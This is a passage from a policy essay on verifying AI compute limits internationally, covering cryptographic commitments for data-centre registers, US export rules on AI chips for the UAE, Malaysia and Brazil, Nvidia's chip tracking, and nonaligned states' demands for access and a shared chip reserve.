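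Any state asked to register its data centres could conclude that inspections would not protect them from attack. A method that Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed for nuclear weapons in 2019 would reduce the danger. The state would commit to a complete list of its sites by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, then reveal one entry for each inspection. With 200 sites and 12 inspections a year, inspectors would learn 12 locations in the first year. If a satellite spotted another data centre, the state would have to show that it was on the original list.

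### Chips on American terms

Many nonaligned states already accept checks on their AI chips because the United States makes those checks a condition of sale. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has received the best terms. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes a July 2026 rule that lets UAE government agencies, approved local companies and eight American firms receive advanced chips there without individual licences. The Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

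The UAE lobbied for this access for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The Commerce Department attributed the change to trade and to Emirati support for the American war against Iran, neither of which concerns chip security. In November 2025 Washington also approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

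In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter sends monthly reports to Washington. A Brazilian cloud company has to wait for a decision on each purchase, while Amazon's Brazilian subsidiary does not. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that Washington cited Brazil's fast-growing data-centre industry and Huawei's cloud business there, without accusing Brazil of deliberately diverting chips.

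The same rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese customers, but only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, which would need roughly a year at 40% of peak speed to reach the example cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A data centre also has to give exporters enough information about its customers. If it refuses, the exporter must assume the worst, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can need a new American authorisation if their use changes. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) adds that Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports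 from them.

Nvidia has decided to make foreign neoclouds use its tracking software, which adds a check by the supplier. Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* reports that the company also said customers in the United States and allied countries should have priority for its best chips. A nonaligned buyer may therefore accept the tracking and still wait longer for its order.

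### Compliance without consent

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip". Data-centre and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, so refusing to comply would be expensive.

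Malaysia is also preparing a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. This resembles the register a treaty would need, but The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the chip disclosures will cover only chips under American export controls, which would leave out Huawei chips. The ministry admits that it does not yet know which operators have customers in China, so even a cooperative host may be unable to tell inspectors who is using its chips.

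Brazil's government has set up a task force and may contest the US rule restricting chip sales. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the government thinks American control of supply gives Washington great influence over the market. Juliana Antonelli, director of a Brazilian institute, considers the security concerns serious but argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) that the rule makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power.

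These governments' compliance is poor evidence that they would agree to the same checks in a treaty. One test of consent is whether a state would keep the checks if another country sold it equally good chips without them. Malaysia probably would not keep all of them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. The UAE is closer to consent, because it sought the deal and negotiated its terms.

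Consent can still be meaningful when a state is offered something in return. The NPT also offered nuclear technology in return for inspections, but its members ratified a text they had helped to negotiate, and the United States cannot rewrite it alone. In contrast, the Commerce Department can add countries to the November rule whenever it sees a risk of diversion, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. Brazil can submit comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 but cannot vote on it.

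### What these states ask for

In international forums, nonaligned governments talk much more about access to AI than about verifying limits on it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance was "also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent and data were most lacking. India hosted the next summit a year later and promoted wider access to the resources needed to build AI.

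Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The summit's joint statement put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has been more cautious about binding rules, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. Gulf governments have pursued access mainly through bilateral deals.

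In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance open to every member state. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect anything, and its mandate excludes military AI. Support for the panel shows that many states want a voice in a UN body, but not that they would let that body inspect their data centres.

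### Designs that would meet these requests

Cryptographic proofs would give smaller states the most influence for the least money, because countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could check American and Chinese claims themselves. A transparent proof system would suit them best. They would still depend on inspectors and on other countries' satellites to find undeclared chips.

An inspectorate could recruit widely and let nonaligned members vote on its rules, but voting would not give them computing power. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a possible model for providing it. The bank has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, and states that meet their inspection obligations can buy it if politics interrupts their normal supply. An AI equivalent could buy 10,000 H100s for about $300 million, at $30,000 each, and rent time on them to members that accepted inspections. Renting would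 keep the chips in one place, which would make them easy to count.

A chip reserve shared by nonaligned states would be small compared with the great powers' data centres, and its value would depend on who could switch it off. If its chips needed licences from Washington, the members would still depend on the United States. To avoid this, they would have to control access jointly, and the supplier would have to give up its power to disable chips it had already sold.

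Washington has little incentive now to offer these states a shared inspectorate and a guaranteed supply of computing. Its export rules already give it monthly reports, customer checks and audits without giving Brazil or Malaysia any say. That advantage will shrink as Chinese chips improve, because buyers will be able to choose the supplier whose conditions they prefer. Washington would get more in return if it made the offer while these states still needed its chips.
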